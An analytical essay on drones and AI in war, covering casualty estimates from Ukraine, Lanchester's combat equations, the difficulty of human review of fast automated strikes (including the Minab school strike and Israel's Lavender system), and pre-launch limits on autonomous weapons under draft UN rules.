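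Leaked Russian death records attribute 177,009 of 194,885 combat deaths, or 91 per cent, to explosions or shrapnel, according to UA.News' *Russian military casualties as of November 25* (2026), so bullets killed few of these soldiers. That category could include artillery shells and mines as well as drones, so the records are only a partial check on the 70 to 80 per cent figure and cannot confirm it.

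Drones can also account for a high share of deaths without raising the total. If artillery killed 800 of the 1,000 soldiers who died in one year, and drones killed 400 of the 500 who died in the next, drones would account for 80 per cent of the second year's deaths even though total deaths had halved.

### How many soldiers have died?

Neither government publishes full figures, and estimates of the Russian dead differ by hundreds of thousands.

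| What is counted or estimated | Up to | Russian dead | Ukrainian dead |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Deaths that researchers have listed individually | Autumn 2026 | 285,881 | 116,000 |
| Deaths in leaked Russian registers | September 2026 | 490,000 | – |
| Registered deaths plus probable unregistered ones | September 2026 | 720,000 | – |
| CSIS estimate | June 2026 | up to 450,000 | 125,000–150,000 |
| *The Economist*'s estimate | October 2026 | 374,000–770,000 | – |

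The list of Russian dead comes from the Russian news outlet Mediazona and the BBC's Russian Service, which have collected obituaries, pictures of graves and similar evidence since 2022. The Ukrainian list comes from the website UALosses, which records another 106,000 soldiers as missing, according to *The Economist* (2026), Fakti.bg's summary of the magazine's estimates. The CSIS figures come from *Russian Blood and Treasure* (Jones and McCabe, 2026).

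The estimate of 720,000 relies on data leaked by hackers who broke into Russia's statistics agency in November 2026. Mediazona and Meduza, another independent Russian outlet, found about 490,000 registered war deaths in the data. They measured how long registration usually takes and used a statistical model to estimate how many deaths had yet to be registered. Fakti.bg's *New Estimate Reveals Scale of Russian Losses* (2026) reports a large margin of error, almost all of it from the most recent 12 months. The agency denies that the hackers obtained its data, though the leaked data match other public statistics.

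The Kyiv Independent's *Russian war death toll likely near 700,000* (2026) explains that drones have made the dead harder to count, because bodies often cannot be recovered from ground under drone surveillance. A soldier may be listed as missing for years before a court declares him dead. Meduza (2026) found that a wave of such rulings since late 2024 had distorted the method Western analysts used to estimate current losses, because the rulings often concerned soldiers who had disappeared much earlier.

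The same delay makes successive estimates an unreliable guide to the trend. Mediazona's *352,000 deaths in four years* (2026) put the Russian toll at 352,000 by the end of 2025. Subtracting that from the later estimate of 720,000 gives 368,000 deaths in the first nine months of 2026, more than the roughly 327,000 killed and wounded that even Ukraine's General Staff claimed for those months. Most of the increase must come from counting missing men whom the earlier estimate left out.

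### Have drones reduced losses?

Ukraine's claims of Russian killed and wounded rose from 106,000 in 2022 to 253,000 in 2023 and 430,000 in 2024, then fell slightly to 418,000 in 2025. Euromaidan Press expected a further fall to about 360,000 in 2026, partly because Russia had replaced massed assaults with infiltration by small groups. Instead, the General Staff's figure reached 449,404 by the end of November, including a record 68,104 that month.

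The small groups are a response to drones. *Russia's war math* (Euromaidan Press, 2025), summarising an analysis by *The Economist*, reports that troops who gather for a large attack are easy to see, so Russia sends a few soldiers at a time into the kill zone to try to take a position. Each strike then hits fewer people, but the army has to keep sending new groups. The Azov Corps attributed the rise in Russian losses in its sector in late 2026 to a shift back towards armoured vehicles. Machines had not replaced these soldiers, and Russian commanders kept sending them into an area where machines could see them.

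Ukraine may have done better. Jones and McCabe estimate that Russia suffered nearly eight casualties for every Ukrainian one in the first half of 2026, up from two or three for much of the war. They credit this largely to Ukraine's drones, including AI-enabled ones, according to NV's *Ratio of Russian to Ukrainian losses at nearly 8-to-1, CSIS says* (2026).

CSIS's estimates also give a rough total for both armies. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia breaks yearly troop losses record in Ukraine at 432,519 casualties* (2026) reports CSIS's January estimate of 500,000 to 600,000 Ukrainian casualties by the end of 2025. In July, CSIS put the figure at 525,000 to 625,000 by the end of June. That implies about 4,000 Ukrainian casualties a month in the first half of 2026, down from an average of 12,000 a month before. Russian casualties rose from an average of about 26,500 a month to at least 30,000.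 Combined casualties would therefore have fallen from about 38,000 a month to about 34,000, a small reduction overall despite the large one for Ukraine.

But subtracting one wide range from another is unreliable. The midpoints of the same reports imply that 17,500 of Ukraine's 25,000 new casualties died, which is hard to believe. By contrast, the UALosses list grew by about 39,000 deaths in the year to October 2026, compared with an average of 21,000 a year before that, though some of the additions must be people who died earlier. Russia Matters' *The Russia-Ukraine War Report Card, July 15, 2026* (2026) cites an unnamed former Western official's estimate of 250,000 to 300,000 Ukrainian casualties by February 2026, about half of CSIS's figure.

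Even if the eight-to-one ratio is right, it reflects one side using drones more effectively against an enemy that kept attacking with infantry, so it doesn't show what would happen if both sides withdrew most of their infantry.

### The Gatling gun

Scharre doubts that robot armies would fight bloodless battles, and cites the Gatling gun as a warning. In his account, its inventor saw the slaughter of the American Civil War and hoped that automating gunfire would reduce the number of soldiers on the battlefield. Instead, mature machine guns contributed to the huge casualties of the First World War.

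Richard Gatling did say something like this, in a letter he wrote 12 years after the Civil War. He had watched troops leave Indianapolis and the wounded, sick and dead come back, and thought of a gun that would let one man do "as much battle duty as a hundred", as American Heritage quotes him. Large armies would become unnecessary and, in the version printed in another American Heritage article, "exposure to battle and disease would be greatly diminished". Scharre's summary leaves out the disease. Gatling stressed that most of the dead had died of sickness and exposure rather than in combat, so he wanted smaller armies partly because army life itself killed people. He was also explaining his motives long after the event, when he had good reason to make them sound humane.

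The Gatling gun is only loosely linked to the trenches of 1914. The United States Army adopted it in 1866 but then mostly ignored it, and the Maxim gun had made it obsolete by 1883. Artillery caused more casualties on the Western Front than machine guns did, and conscription and railways supplied the millions of men. The Gatling gun also did not remove soldiers from the front, since its crew stood beside the infantry and the enemy attacked on foot. Two armies of robots, by contrast, would fire largely at each other's robots.

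The precedent still gives reason to doubt that a more productive weapon leads to a smaller army. If one gunner can do the work of a hundred riflemen, a government can either send 99 men home or give guns to all hundred. European governments facing a peer enemy armed as many men as they could.

### When one side runs out of machines

An equation from 1914 gives a simple picture of a battle between two automated forces. Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, assumed that each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemy units still firing. If $A$ and $B$ are the numbers of machines on the two sides,

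$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -bB, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -aA$$

where $a$ is the number of enemy machines that each of A's machines destroys per hour, and $b$ is the same for B's. The equations assume that every machine can see and shoot at any enemy machine, that it switches to a new target as soon as it has destroyed the last one, that $a$ and $b$ stay constant, and that neither side receives reinforcements.

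Dividing one equation by the other removes time, and integrating gives

$$a\left(A_0^2 - A^2\right) = b\left(B_0^2 - B^2\right)$$

where $A_0$ and $B_0$ are the numbers at the start. This is Lanchester's square law: a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers. Suppose that 1,000 machines fight 800 of equal quality until one side has none left. The larger force ends with

$$\sqrt{1{,}000^2 - 800^2} = 600$$

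The larger force has lost 400 of its 1,000 machines and destroyed all 800 of its opponent's. Its initial lead of 25 per cent has this effect because the lead grows during the fight. By the time the smaller force is down to 400 machines, the larger one still has about 720. To win, the smaller force would need machines more than 1.56 times as effective, since $(1{,}000/800)^2 \approx 1.56$.

Conditions in real battles could change this result. If jamming halved the rate at which the larger force destroyed machines, the smaller force would win with about 370 left. Hills and woods might prevent machines from concentrating their fire. If machines fought only one-on-one, the losses would be equal and the larger force would end with 200 machines instead of 600. The same would be true if every machine were a single-use drone that destroyed itself and exactly one enemy drone. Resupply may be the most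 serious omission. Molloy reports that Ukraine used more than 200,000 short-range drones a month in 2025, or about 280 an hour along the whole front, so a force that was losing at noon might have hundreds of new machines by evening.

The equations also leave out the people. Suppose the losing side still has 1,000 operators, technicians and guards when its last machine fails, and the winner has 600 machines above them. The best outcome is that the losing commander surrenders then, or earlier, when he sees the balance shifting. The battle would then have destroyed 1,200 machines and might have killed nobody. This is the strongest case for expecting automation to save soldiers' lives, but the commander needs time to decide, and somebody on the winning side must be able to accept the surrender and call off the machines.

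Soldiers may have very little time to withdraw. In Lanchester's model, the battle lasts about 11 hours if each machine takes ten hours on average to destroy an enemy machine, but only about 11 minutes if it takes ten minutes. Soldiers cannot walk out of a kill zone in 11 minutes, and the law allows an enemy to attack retreating troops who have not surrendered. If each kilometre of the retreat carried a 2 per cent risk of death, about 100 of the 1,000 would die crossing a zone five kilometres deep, and about 260 would die crossing one 15 kilometres deep. Most of the deaths in an automated battle could therefore come after the fight between the machines had been won.

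Some soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered to drones, as two Russians did in 2025 by holding up a cardboard sign, but this seems to be rare. The Azov Corps reported killing 6,753 Russians and taking 20 prisoners. Some soldiers may have refused to surrender, and others may have died before any Ukrainian could tell that they wanted to.

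## Why is it hard for people to supervise fast automated combat?

A supervisor can stop a mistaken attack only by noticing the mistake, deciding to intervene and getting an order to the weapon before it strikes. That takes time, a working communications link, accurate information and sustained attention. Fast automated combat makes all four harder to ensure, though supervision is much easier in some kinds of fighting than in others.

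### Time

The number of people an army needs to check every attack is

$$R = \lambda t$$

where $R$ is the number of reviewers at work at any moment, $\lambda$ is the number of attacks per hour, and $t$ is the length of each review in hours. Engineers call this relation Little's law, and it works for any queue. If 20 customers an hour enter a shop and each stays 15 minutes, the shop holds five of them on average.

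The American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, shows what the formula means in practice. American forces, whose part of the campaign was called Operation Epic Fury, reportedly carried out nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours. That is one every 48 seconds, or 75 an hour. If each strike had received 30 minutes of review,

$$R = 75 \times 0.5 = 37.5$$

so about 38 people would have had to work continuously.

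The figure of 900 is often repeated but uncertain. RBC-Ukraine's *US massive operation* traces it to a social media post by a Fox News correspondent. The War Zone's *Iran Is Under Attack* cites an American official and credits all the strikes to the United States, but the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Evening Special Report February 28 2026* (2026) credits them to the United States and Israel together. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave a firmer number of more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours at a press briefing, published as the Department of War's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. That is about 42 targets an hour, so if one person spent half an hour reviewing each target, 21 people would have to work at once. Over the whole campaign, American forces hit 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Breaking Defense's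 *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026). That is about 14 an hour, which would need only seven reviewers at a time.

Much of the review could also have taken place before the war. Caine said the operation followed months, and in some cases years, of planning, and the Israeli military said it had spent "thousands of hours" building a list of targets with the Americans, according to Hvylya's *1,000 Targets in 24 Hours*. Jessica Dorsey, a researcher at Utrecht University, told the Financial Times that planners might have chosen the targets long before, but that AI might also have generated some quickly, according to Mail.ru's *FT*. The rate of strikes therefore doesn't show how long people spent on each one.

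The formula also leaves out delay. More reviewers let an army check more attacks at once, but they don't make each check faster. If a missile launcher will drive away in ten minutes, a half-hour review will finish too late. Delays also grow when targets appear in bursts. If all 75 of an hour's targets appear in the first minute, 38 reviewers need the full hour to check them.

In a war between rival powers, delay may be a bigger problem than staff numbers. Ukraine uses about 280 short-range drones an hour. Spending half an hour reviewing each one would take 140 reviewers, and a large army could find that many. But many of those drones attack people and vehicles that would have moved before the review ended.

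### Communication

A supervisor who sees a mistake in time still has to send the weapon an order to stop. Jamming blocks that order, and it is also one reason armies are moving towards autonomous weapons, which can keep fighting without a link to an operator.

Suppose a drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour towards a military lorry carrying a jammer, which cuts the drone's link to its supervisor within 300 metres. The drone's video reaches her three seconds late. She needs five seconds to notice a family beside the lorry and decide to call off the attack, and her order takes another second to arrive. The drone covers 250 metres in those nine seconds, so she can save the family only if they are visible when the drone is at least 550 metres away. At that distance, a standing adult is about two pixels tall in the simple camera described earlier. Nobody can protect a person who walks up to the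 lorry in the last 11 seconds, because by then the drone is inside the jammed area.

The army has to decide beforehand what a drone should do if it loses its link to the operator. If the drone breaks off, the enemy can stop every attack with a jammer, so commanders have a strong reason to let it carry on, even though nobody can then recall it. Drones with last-stage guidance already carry on without a link.

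Losing control of a drone can be dangerous even without an enemy. Hehir (2026) reports in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that a drone in a United States Navy test escaped human control for three minutes and caused a tugboat to capsize, and the Coast Guard had to rescue the captain. In *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, Project Ploughshares asks whether control is meaningful if a person supervises a fleet of drones but cannot intervene in real time. During an attack in which communications are jammed, that person cannot intervene and may not be able to see what the drones are doing.

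### Information

A distant supervisor knows the target mainly through a screen, which might show a box around a vehicle labelled "lorry, 0.95" or a point on a map labelled "naval facility". Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, argues in Computer Weekly's *Will autonomous weapons make humans passive participants in war?* that the person who is supposed to oversee such a system comes to rely on what it presents. More time helps little if the label is wrong and nothing else on the screen contradicts it.

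This seems to be part of what happened in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war. Two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that new walls and entrances separated it from the base by 2017, and by 2018 the grounds had a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noted changes to the site in 2019, but the system used to record them wasn't connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the school as a military facility.

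That entry went into the Maven Smart System, decision-support software made by the American company Palantir. Maven combines more than 150 sources of data, and American officials said the Pentagon used it to identify priority targets and help choose weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven listed the school as a recommended target for the first day.

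The Pentagon opened an investigation in March but had not published its findings by 23 October, when EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) described the role of AI as unresolved. Most of what is known comes from unnamed officials who took part. They told reporters that the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming attack had left less time to check targets. Maven cut work on target lists from hours to several minutes. The officials also said that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied too heavily on the software and expected it to flag outdated intelligence, though it is unclear why they expected this. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

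*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a different view from former officers and people familiar with the campaign. They blame the people who built the target list, and think software that compared old and new satellite images might have caught the change. An internet search could also have found the school. This view fits the later account better than the headline suggests, because people let the record go out of date and others then assumed that a machine would detect the error.

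A person apparently also made the final decision to strike the school in Minab. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Nobody has claimed that the missiles selected the school autonomously, so Minab is evidence that keeping a person in the loop is a weak safeguard.

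In September, a UN fact-finding mission found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". It also found reasonable grounds to believe that both the attack and a strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people were war crimes, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. These findings concern the United States' obligations to the people in the school, and they hold whether the error began with an analyst or a program.

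Investigators cannot tell from one strike whether Maven raised or lowered civilian harm across 13,000 targets. They would need error rates for strikes with and without AI, and the records may not exist. When critics asked about American strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had played a part, according to Hehir.

### Attention

Checking a machine that is nearly always right is dull, and people do it badly. If one recommendation in 100 is wrong and a reviewer checks two an hour, the reviewer will see a mistake about once every 50 working hours. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Within about half an hour, they began to miss more of the jumps.

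Operators can also have too much work. In the earlier staffing example, better software let one operator control ten machines. If each machine needs a decision every two minutes and each decision takes 15 seconds, the operator has 150 seconds of work every 120 seconds. She has to rush the decisions or let some machines wait.

Either problem encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The best-known military examples are from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. On 23 March, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radar missile. The Patriot's crew fired, killing both men aboard the aircraft. A British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide and that their training hadn't focused on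 spotting false alarms. They also had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace because much of their communications equipment hadn't arrived. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed as well.

The next day, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery after the plane's instruments warned of a hostile radar. The strike damaged the battery's radar but hurt nobody. On 2 April, in the case Lewis described, a Patriot crew shot down an American F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile.

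The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. This approach would make sense under a heavy missile attack, but Iraq made nine ballistic-missile attacks in the campaign while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each attack. With so many friendly aircraft in the air, even a very low error rate could produce many false alarms, as with the software that flags civilians in a crowded town.

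Experiments help separate automation bias from the other problems those crews faced. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students do simulated flight tasks that included watching gauges. Half of them had a computer aid that announced when a gauge needed attention. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and the students knew the gauges were reliable.

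Professionals can make similar errors. In a related simulator study of 25 airline pilots, those who received a false engine-fire warning shut down the engine even though other instruments did not show a fire.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults from nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, received advice from a supposed human analyst or AI system, and could then change their answer. People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course on AI might therefore make supervisors more trusting without making them better at spotting mistakes.

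In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, more than 500 participants saw pictures of enemy fighters and civilians in quick succession. They then had to remember which kind of person one picture had shown and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

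The last two experiments tested members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers. A targeting officer has more training and more to lose, but may also have seen the software give thousands of good recommendations. The Patriot crews and the Central Command staff who expected Maven to catch stale data show that military training does not remove the problem. Neither case shows how often it occurs, because investigators mostly study checks that failed.

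In *Key Questions on the Role of Technology in the Expanding Middle East* (Hendrix, Jahangir and Lennett, 2026), Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that the distinction between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons is superficial in practice. Often, she says, all that separates them is a person prone to automation bias. This goes too far as a general rule. The Ukrainian operators who read the cardboard sign had orders to strike and stopped anyway. But they were watching two men on live video, and it is much easier to have doubts in that situation than when approving a line in a database.

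### Twenty seconds per name in Gaza

The most disputed case of hurried review is Israel's use of Lavender, a system that helped its army identify suspected militants in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, after interviewing six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that at its peak it marked about 37,000 as suspects. Officers had checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 10 per cent were wrongly marked, having either a loose connection to a militant group or none.

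According to Abraham's sources, the army then let officers treat the list largely as if it were a human decision. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the person was a man. This would catch a woman the software had listed by mistake, but not a male teacher or aid worker. If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, it contained about 3,700 people listed by mistake. The sources did not say that the army attacked everyone on the list.

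The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether somebody is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed fighters whom soldiers could attack. It said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful. The military and the six officers who described the system agree that it existed and that people approved the strikes, but they disagree about how the army used the list and how carefully anybody checked it. The officers had direct experience, so their testimony is substantial evidence, but they were anonymous, and outsiders have not been able to compare their account with the army's records.

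If Abraham's sources are right, the army hurried its review of the names Lavender produced because it wanted more targets sooner. Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, repeats the figures of 37,000 names and 20 seconds and says that machines are now making life-and-death decisions faster than people can meaningfully review them, but Lavender, as its critics describe it, did not force anybody to decide in 20 seconds. At half an hour for each name, 100 analysts working eight hours a day could have reviewed all 37,000 in about 23 days, and the war had lasted six months when Abraham's article appeared.

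### Does speed force people out of the decision?

Missile attacks often happen too fast for a person to judge every defensive shot. A missile flying at 900 metres a second that appears 27 kilometres from a ship will arrive in 30 seconds. If 12 come at once, a sailor who had to approve each interception would have 2.5 seconds for each, even if he needed no time to understand the situation. He can instead turn the automatic defences on when an attack seems likely and off when a friendly aircraft approaches.

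Drone interception is somewhat slower. At 500 kilometres an hour, a jet-powered drone takes six minutes to cover 50 kilometres, so an operator has time to study a single drone. If 50 arrive at once, one operator has about seven seconds for each. Ten operators would have over a minute for each, if their radar picture is clear and somebody has divided the drones among them. A mistake usually wastes only an interceptor, but as the Patriot cases show, crewed aircraft may be in the same airspace.

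The argument is much weaker for planned strikes on buildings. Pentagon officials wanted to hit many targets at once to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, but people could still review each target beforehand. The walls around the Minab school had been visible for about nine years, so there was time to notice them before the strikes.

An early review can go out of date, so human reviewers would normally check a target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before an attack, according to Albergotti. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours. To finish within a day, an army would need about 21 reviewers on duty at a time, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. Over two days, it would need half as many. The United States had recently made such checks harder to staff. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm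 by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one, the Los Angeles Times reports. None of them reviewed the school. It is uncertain whether they would have spotted the mistake, but the shortage of reviewers resulted from a political choice rather than from Iranian missiles.

Mobile targets are harder to review. A launcher that has come out of a tunnel may fire within minutes, so a longer review raises the risk that its missile will kill people. A commander could reasonably accept a shorter review in open desert than beside a block of flats.

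Ground fighting mostly leaves more time for supervision. A robot moving at five kilometres an hour takes 12 minutes to cross a kilometre, and a siege of a dugout can last for hours. Some decisions must still be made very quickly, such as when a soldier with an anti-tank weapon appears 30 metres away. But, as with Arkin's robot, the owner can risk losing the machine while a supervisor looks again. The main obstacle to supervision on the ground is more likely to be a broken communications link than a lack of time.

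Software can give people more time. In a statement broadcast in Democracy Now!'s *Speeding Up the "Kill Chain"*, Cooper said that AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. If preparing a target once took five hours and now takes ten minutes, the army can use the saved time to check the target more thoroughly or to prepare 29 more. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told a conference that he wanted people and machines to catch each other's mistakes, according to Breaking Defense. In Iran, much of the time saved seems to have gone into hitting more targets. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, found that the United States and Israel reported hitting more targets in 100 hours than the American-led coalition had in its first six months against Islamic State.

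### The fear of being slower

Even a commander who values human review may drop it if he expects the enemy to do so. Suppose that two forces of 1,000 equal machines meet, and each machine takes ten minutes on average to destroy an enemy machine. Side A then adds a two-minute check by a person, so its machines take 12. Under Lanchester's square law, A loses all its machines while B still has

$$1{,}000\sqrt{1 - \frac{10}{12}} \approx 408$$

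Each side does better by dropping the human check, whatever the other does. But if both drop it, they are as evenly matched as if both had kept it, and both make more mistakes. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Some people in the industry promote speed as the way to win. Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, wrote in *The Economist* in 2025 that forces led by AI agents would win before weaker opponents "even grasp that the game is under way", as Project Ploughshares reports. Such claims can increase the pressure to speed up even if they are wrong, because rivals have to plan for them being right. Official promises offer little reassurance, since most military powers say they want people to oversee these weapons but give few details, and Russia has told the UN that it is not greatly concerned about keeping full direct control, according to Computer Weekly.

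The calculation includes the time the check takes but not the weapons it can save. If one target in five is a decoy, an army that attacks without checking wastes 200 of every 1,000 single-use drones. An army whose reviewers recognise the decoys before launch can send those 200 at real targets. The faster force probably still wins an 11-minute duel, but careful review may be worth the delay in a war that lasts for years and uses up drones faster than factories can replace them.

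Competition also doesn't explain every hurried decision. Iran's air defences were already badly weakened when the campaign began, and Israel had overwhelming superiority in Gaza, so neither Iran nor Hamas was about to win by approving targets faster. Commanders fighting a peer with similar machines could justify the same haste much more easily on military grounds.

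## What control could people keep, and would rival states accept it?

People who cannot approve every shot can still decide what a group of machines may attack, where, for how long and how many times. A commander sets these limits before launch, so they apply even when jamming cuts the radio link. These limits can remove much of the danger to civilians, depending on what the commander allows and how reliably the software stays within them. Most governments want a treaty that makes such limits compulsory, but the United States and Russia oppose one. Neither side in a war could easily check what the other's software does.

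### From order to strike

A group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) has spent years drafting such limits at the United Nations in Geneva. Its draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) asks states to restrict the types of target, the area and duration of an operation, and the number of attacks that a weapon can make on its own. People should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or it should shut itself down. States should also test these weapons in realistic conditions and investigate suspected violations. The draft was provisional, but it gives a good idea of what control before launch could mean.

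In a hypothetical mission, a brigade expects enemy armour to cross a six-by-four-kilometre district whose inhabitants have left. The enemy jams radio links there, so the brigade plans to send 12 small single-use drones that choose their own targets. The commander's order allows them to attack only armoured vehicles, only inside the district, and only between 14:00 and 14:40.

Before the commander signs, officers check recent video for evidence that people have stayed behind, and ask aid organisations whether they are sending a convoy. They also compare the mission's conditions with those in which engineers tested the software. If the tests took place in summer and the district is under snow, the commander should postpone the attack or choose another weapon.

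A technician loads the boundary, the times and the target profile into each drone, and headquarters keeps a signed copy. The drones take off at 13:50 and navigate by comparing camera images with a stored map. Each warhead stays locked until the drone's computer calculates that the drone is inside the permitted area and the clock reaches 14:00. This method of navigation can be off by 200 metres, so the officers draw the boundary 200 metres inside the district's real edge, which shrinks the permitted area from 24 square kilometres to about 20.

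At 14:12 one drone detects an object that its software scores at 0.93 for "tank", above the threshold of 0.90. It circles to view the object from another angle, checks the image for people nearby, and rechecks its position and the time. If any check fails, it resumes its search. Otherwise it dives at the object. At 14:40 every drone that hasn't attacked disarms its warhead and lands in a field the officers picked beforehand.

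The number of attacks is easy to limit here, since 12 single-use drones can attack at most 12 times. If the commander wants at most five attacks, launching five drones is safer than launching 12 and relying on them to count one another's strikes over a jammed radio.

Keeping records is harder. Each drone can store the image, score, position and time behind every decision, but its explosion may destroy the memory investigators most need. A second drone could film the strike from a distance, or the attacking drone could transmit a few images before impact if it still has a link. Even if both fail, investigators can compare the signed order with the place and time of the explosion.

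The mission would count as autonomous under the definition the expert group agreed in September 2026. According to an automatic transcript published by the UN, the chair explained that the definition includes a system that itself determines which objects within a class of targets to attack. He contrasted this with people determining a specific group of targets themselves, such as a particular formation. His explanation doesn't settle how far drones may search for a formation that has scattered.

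### Which risks remain?

| Limit in the order | Risk it reduces | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicles only | Attacks on pedestrians, cars and homes | A bulldozer or tractor that looks like armour |
| One evacuated district | Attacks in places full of civilians | Residents who stayed or have come back |
| 40 minutes | Attacks long after the officers' checks | Changes during the 40 minutes |
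| 12 single-use drones | A long series of mistaken attacks | The same mistake by several drones |
| Break off near people | Harm to bystanders the camera can see | People indoors, under trees or in the vehicle |
| Disarm and land at 14:40 | Armed drones left in the district | A faulty fuse, or a crash on the way |

The limits on area and time work by reducing the number of civilians whom the drones encounter. If the drones see every vehicle in the area, the expected number of civilian vehicles they wrongly flag in one mission is

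$$E = \rho A T f$$

where $\rho$ is the number of civilian vehicles that appear per square kilometre per hour, $A$ is the area, $T$ is the duration in hours, and $f$ is the fraction of civilian vehicles that the software takes for armour. Suppose that $\rho$ is 0.05 in the evacuated district and $f$ is 2 per cent. Then

$$E = 0.05 \times 20 \times \tfrac{40}{60} \times 0.02 \approx 0.013$$

or about one civilian vehicle in 75 missions. In a town with 100 times as much traffic, the same drones would flag 1.3 civilian vehicles per mission. But an army that flew 1,000 missions a day over evacuated districts would still flag about 13 civilian vehicles a day.

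Software can also identify an armoured vehicle correctly and still attack the wrong people. Ukrainian police have used armoured vehicles to evacuate civilians from front-line towns, and armies use them as ambulances. A crew that has climbed out of its tank with raised hands is also protected. The officers can reduce these risks by asking about evacuations beforehand and by programming the drones to break off when they detect people outside a vehicle. A commander may be reluctant to include that instruction because it would also protect enemy soldiers who walk beside their tanks.

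Restricting a drone to armoured vehicles in an evacuated area would have kept it away from the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, but an army that wanted to hit the station would not have imposed that restriction.

### Can anyone fairly take the blame?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that an army should not use a weapon if nobody can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes. Suppose one of the 12 drones destroys a tractor and kills the farmer. The programmers may have warned the army that the software makes mistakes, and the commander didn't choose the tractor. Punishing the drone would be pointless, since it cannot suffer or feel guilt. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons was wrong because nobody could fairly take the blame.

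Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) makes a legal version of this argument in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*. Once jamming cuts a drone's link, its operators can be held responsible only for decisions they made before launch, when they chose a category of target rather than a specific person. International criminal law generally requires intent, so a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if an unsupervised weapon kills someone unforeseeably. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants enforceable duties for states that use unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that make them.

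Others reply that commanders remain responsible because they decide to use the weapon. An artillery officer also doesn't know exactly whom a shell will hit, but must consider who might be there. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt has defended this view for autonomous weapons, and the experts' December draft also states that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

How well this reply works depends on what the commander knew. If video showed families returning to the district and he launched anyway, the case against him is much like the case against an officer who shells a village. If he never read the test results, he failed to take precautions, and his superiors could discipline him even if prosecutors could not prove intent. But if everyone worked carefully and a fault that no test had revealed killed the farmer, probably nobody deserves to go to prison. The same is true when a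 hidden defect sends an ordinary shell into a farmhouse, and few people would ban artillery for that reason.

The argument for banning autonomous weapons is stronger when the limits on where and how long they operate are loose. A commander can reasonably answer for what drones do in 40 minutes over 20 square kilometres that his officers have studied. If he sends them to search a city for a day, it is much harder to say which deaths are his fault. Courts or armies could blame him for launching them at all, but they would have to treat an order with such loose limits as an offence in itself. A treaty could define which limits are too loose.

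Fair blame also requires evidence. If the drone's memory burned and no other camera recorded the attack, investigators may never learn whether the drone attacked the tractor by mistake or was aiming at a tank beside it. States can owe compensation for unlawful attacks even without proof that a particular officer meant to commit one, but the victims must first show whose drone it was and what happened.

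### Is existing law enough?

The ICRC (2026) thinks limits set mission by mission should be based on a binding treaty. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately foresee or control, and those that target people directly. The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature", meaning objects that are military whatever they are doing, such as tanks and warships.

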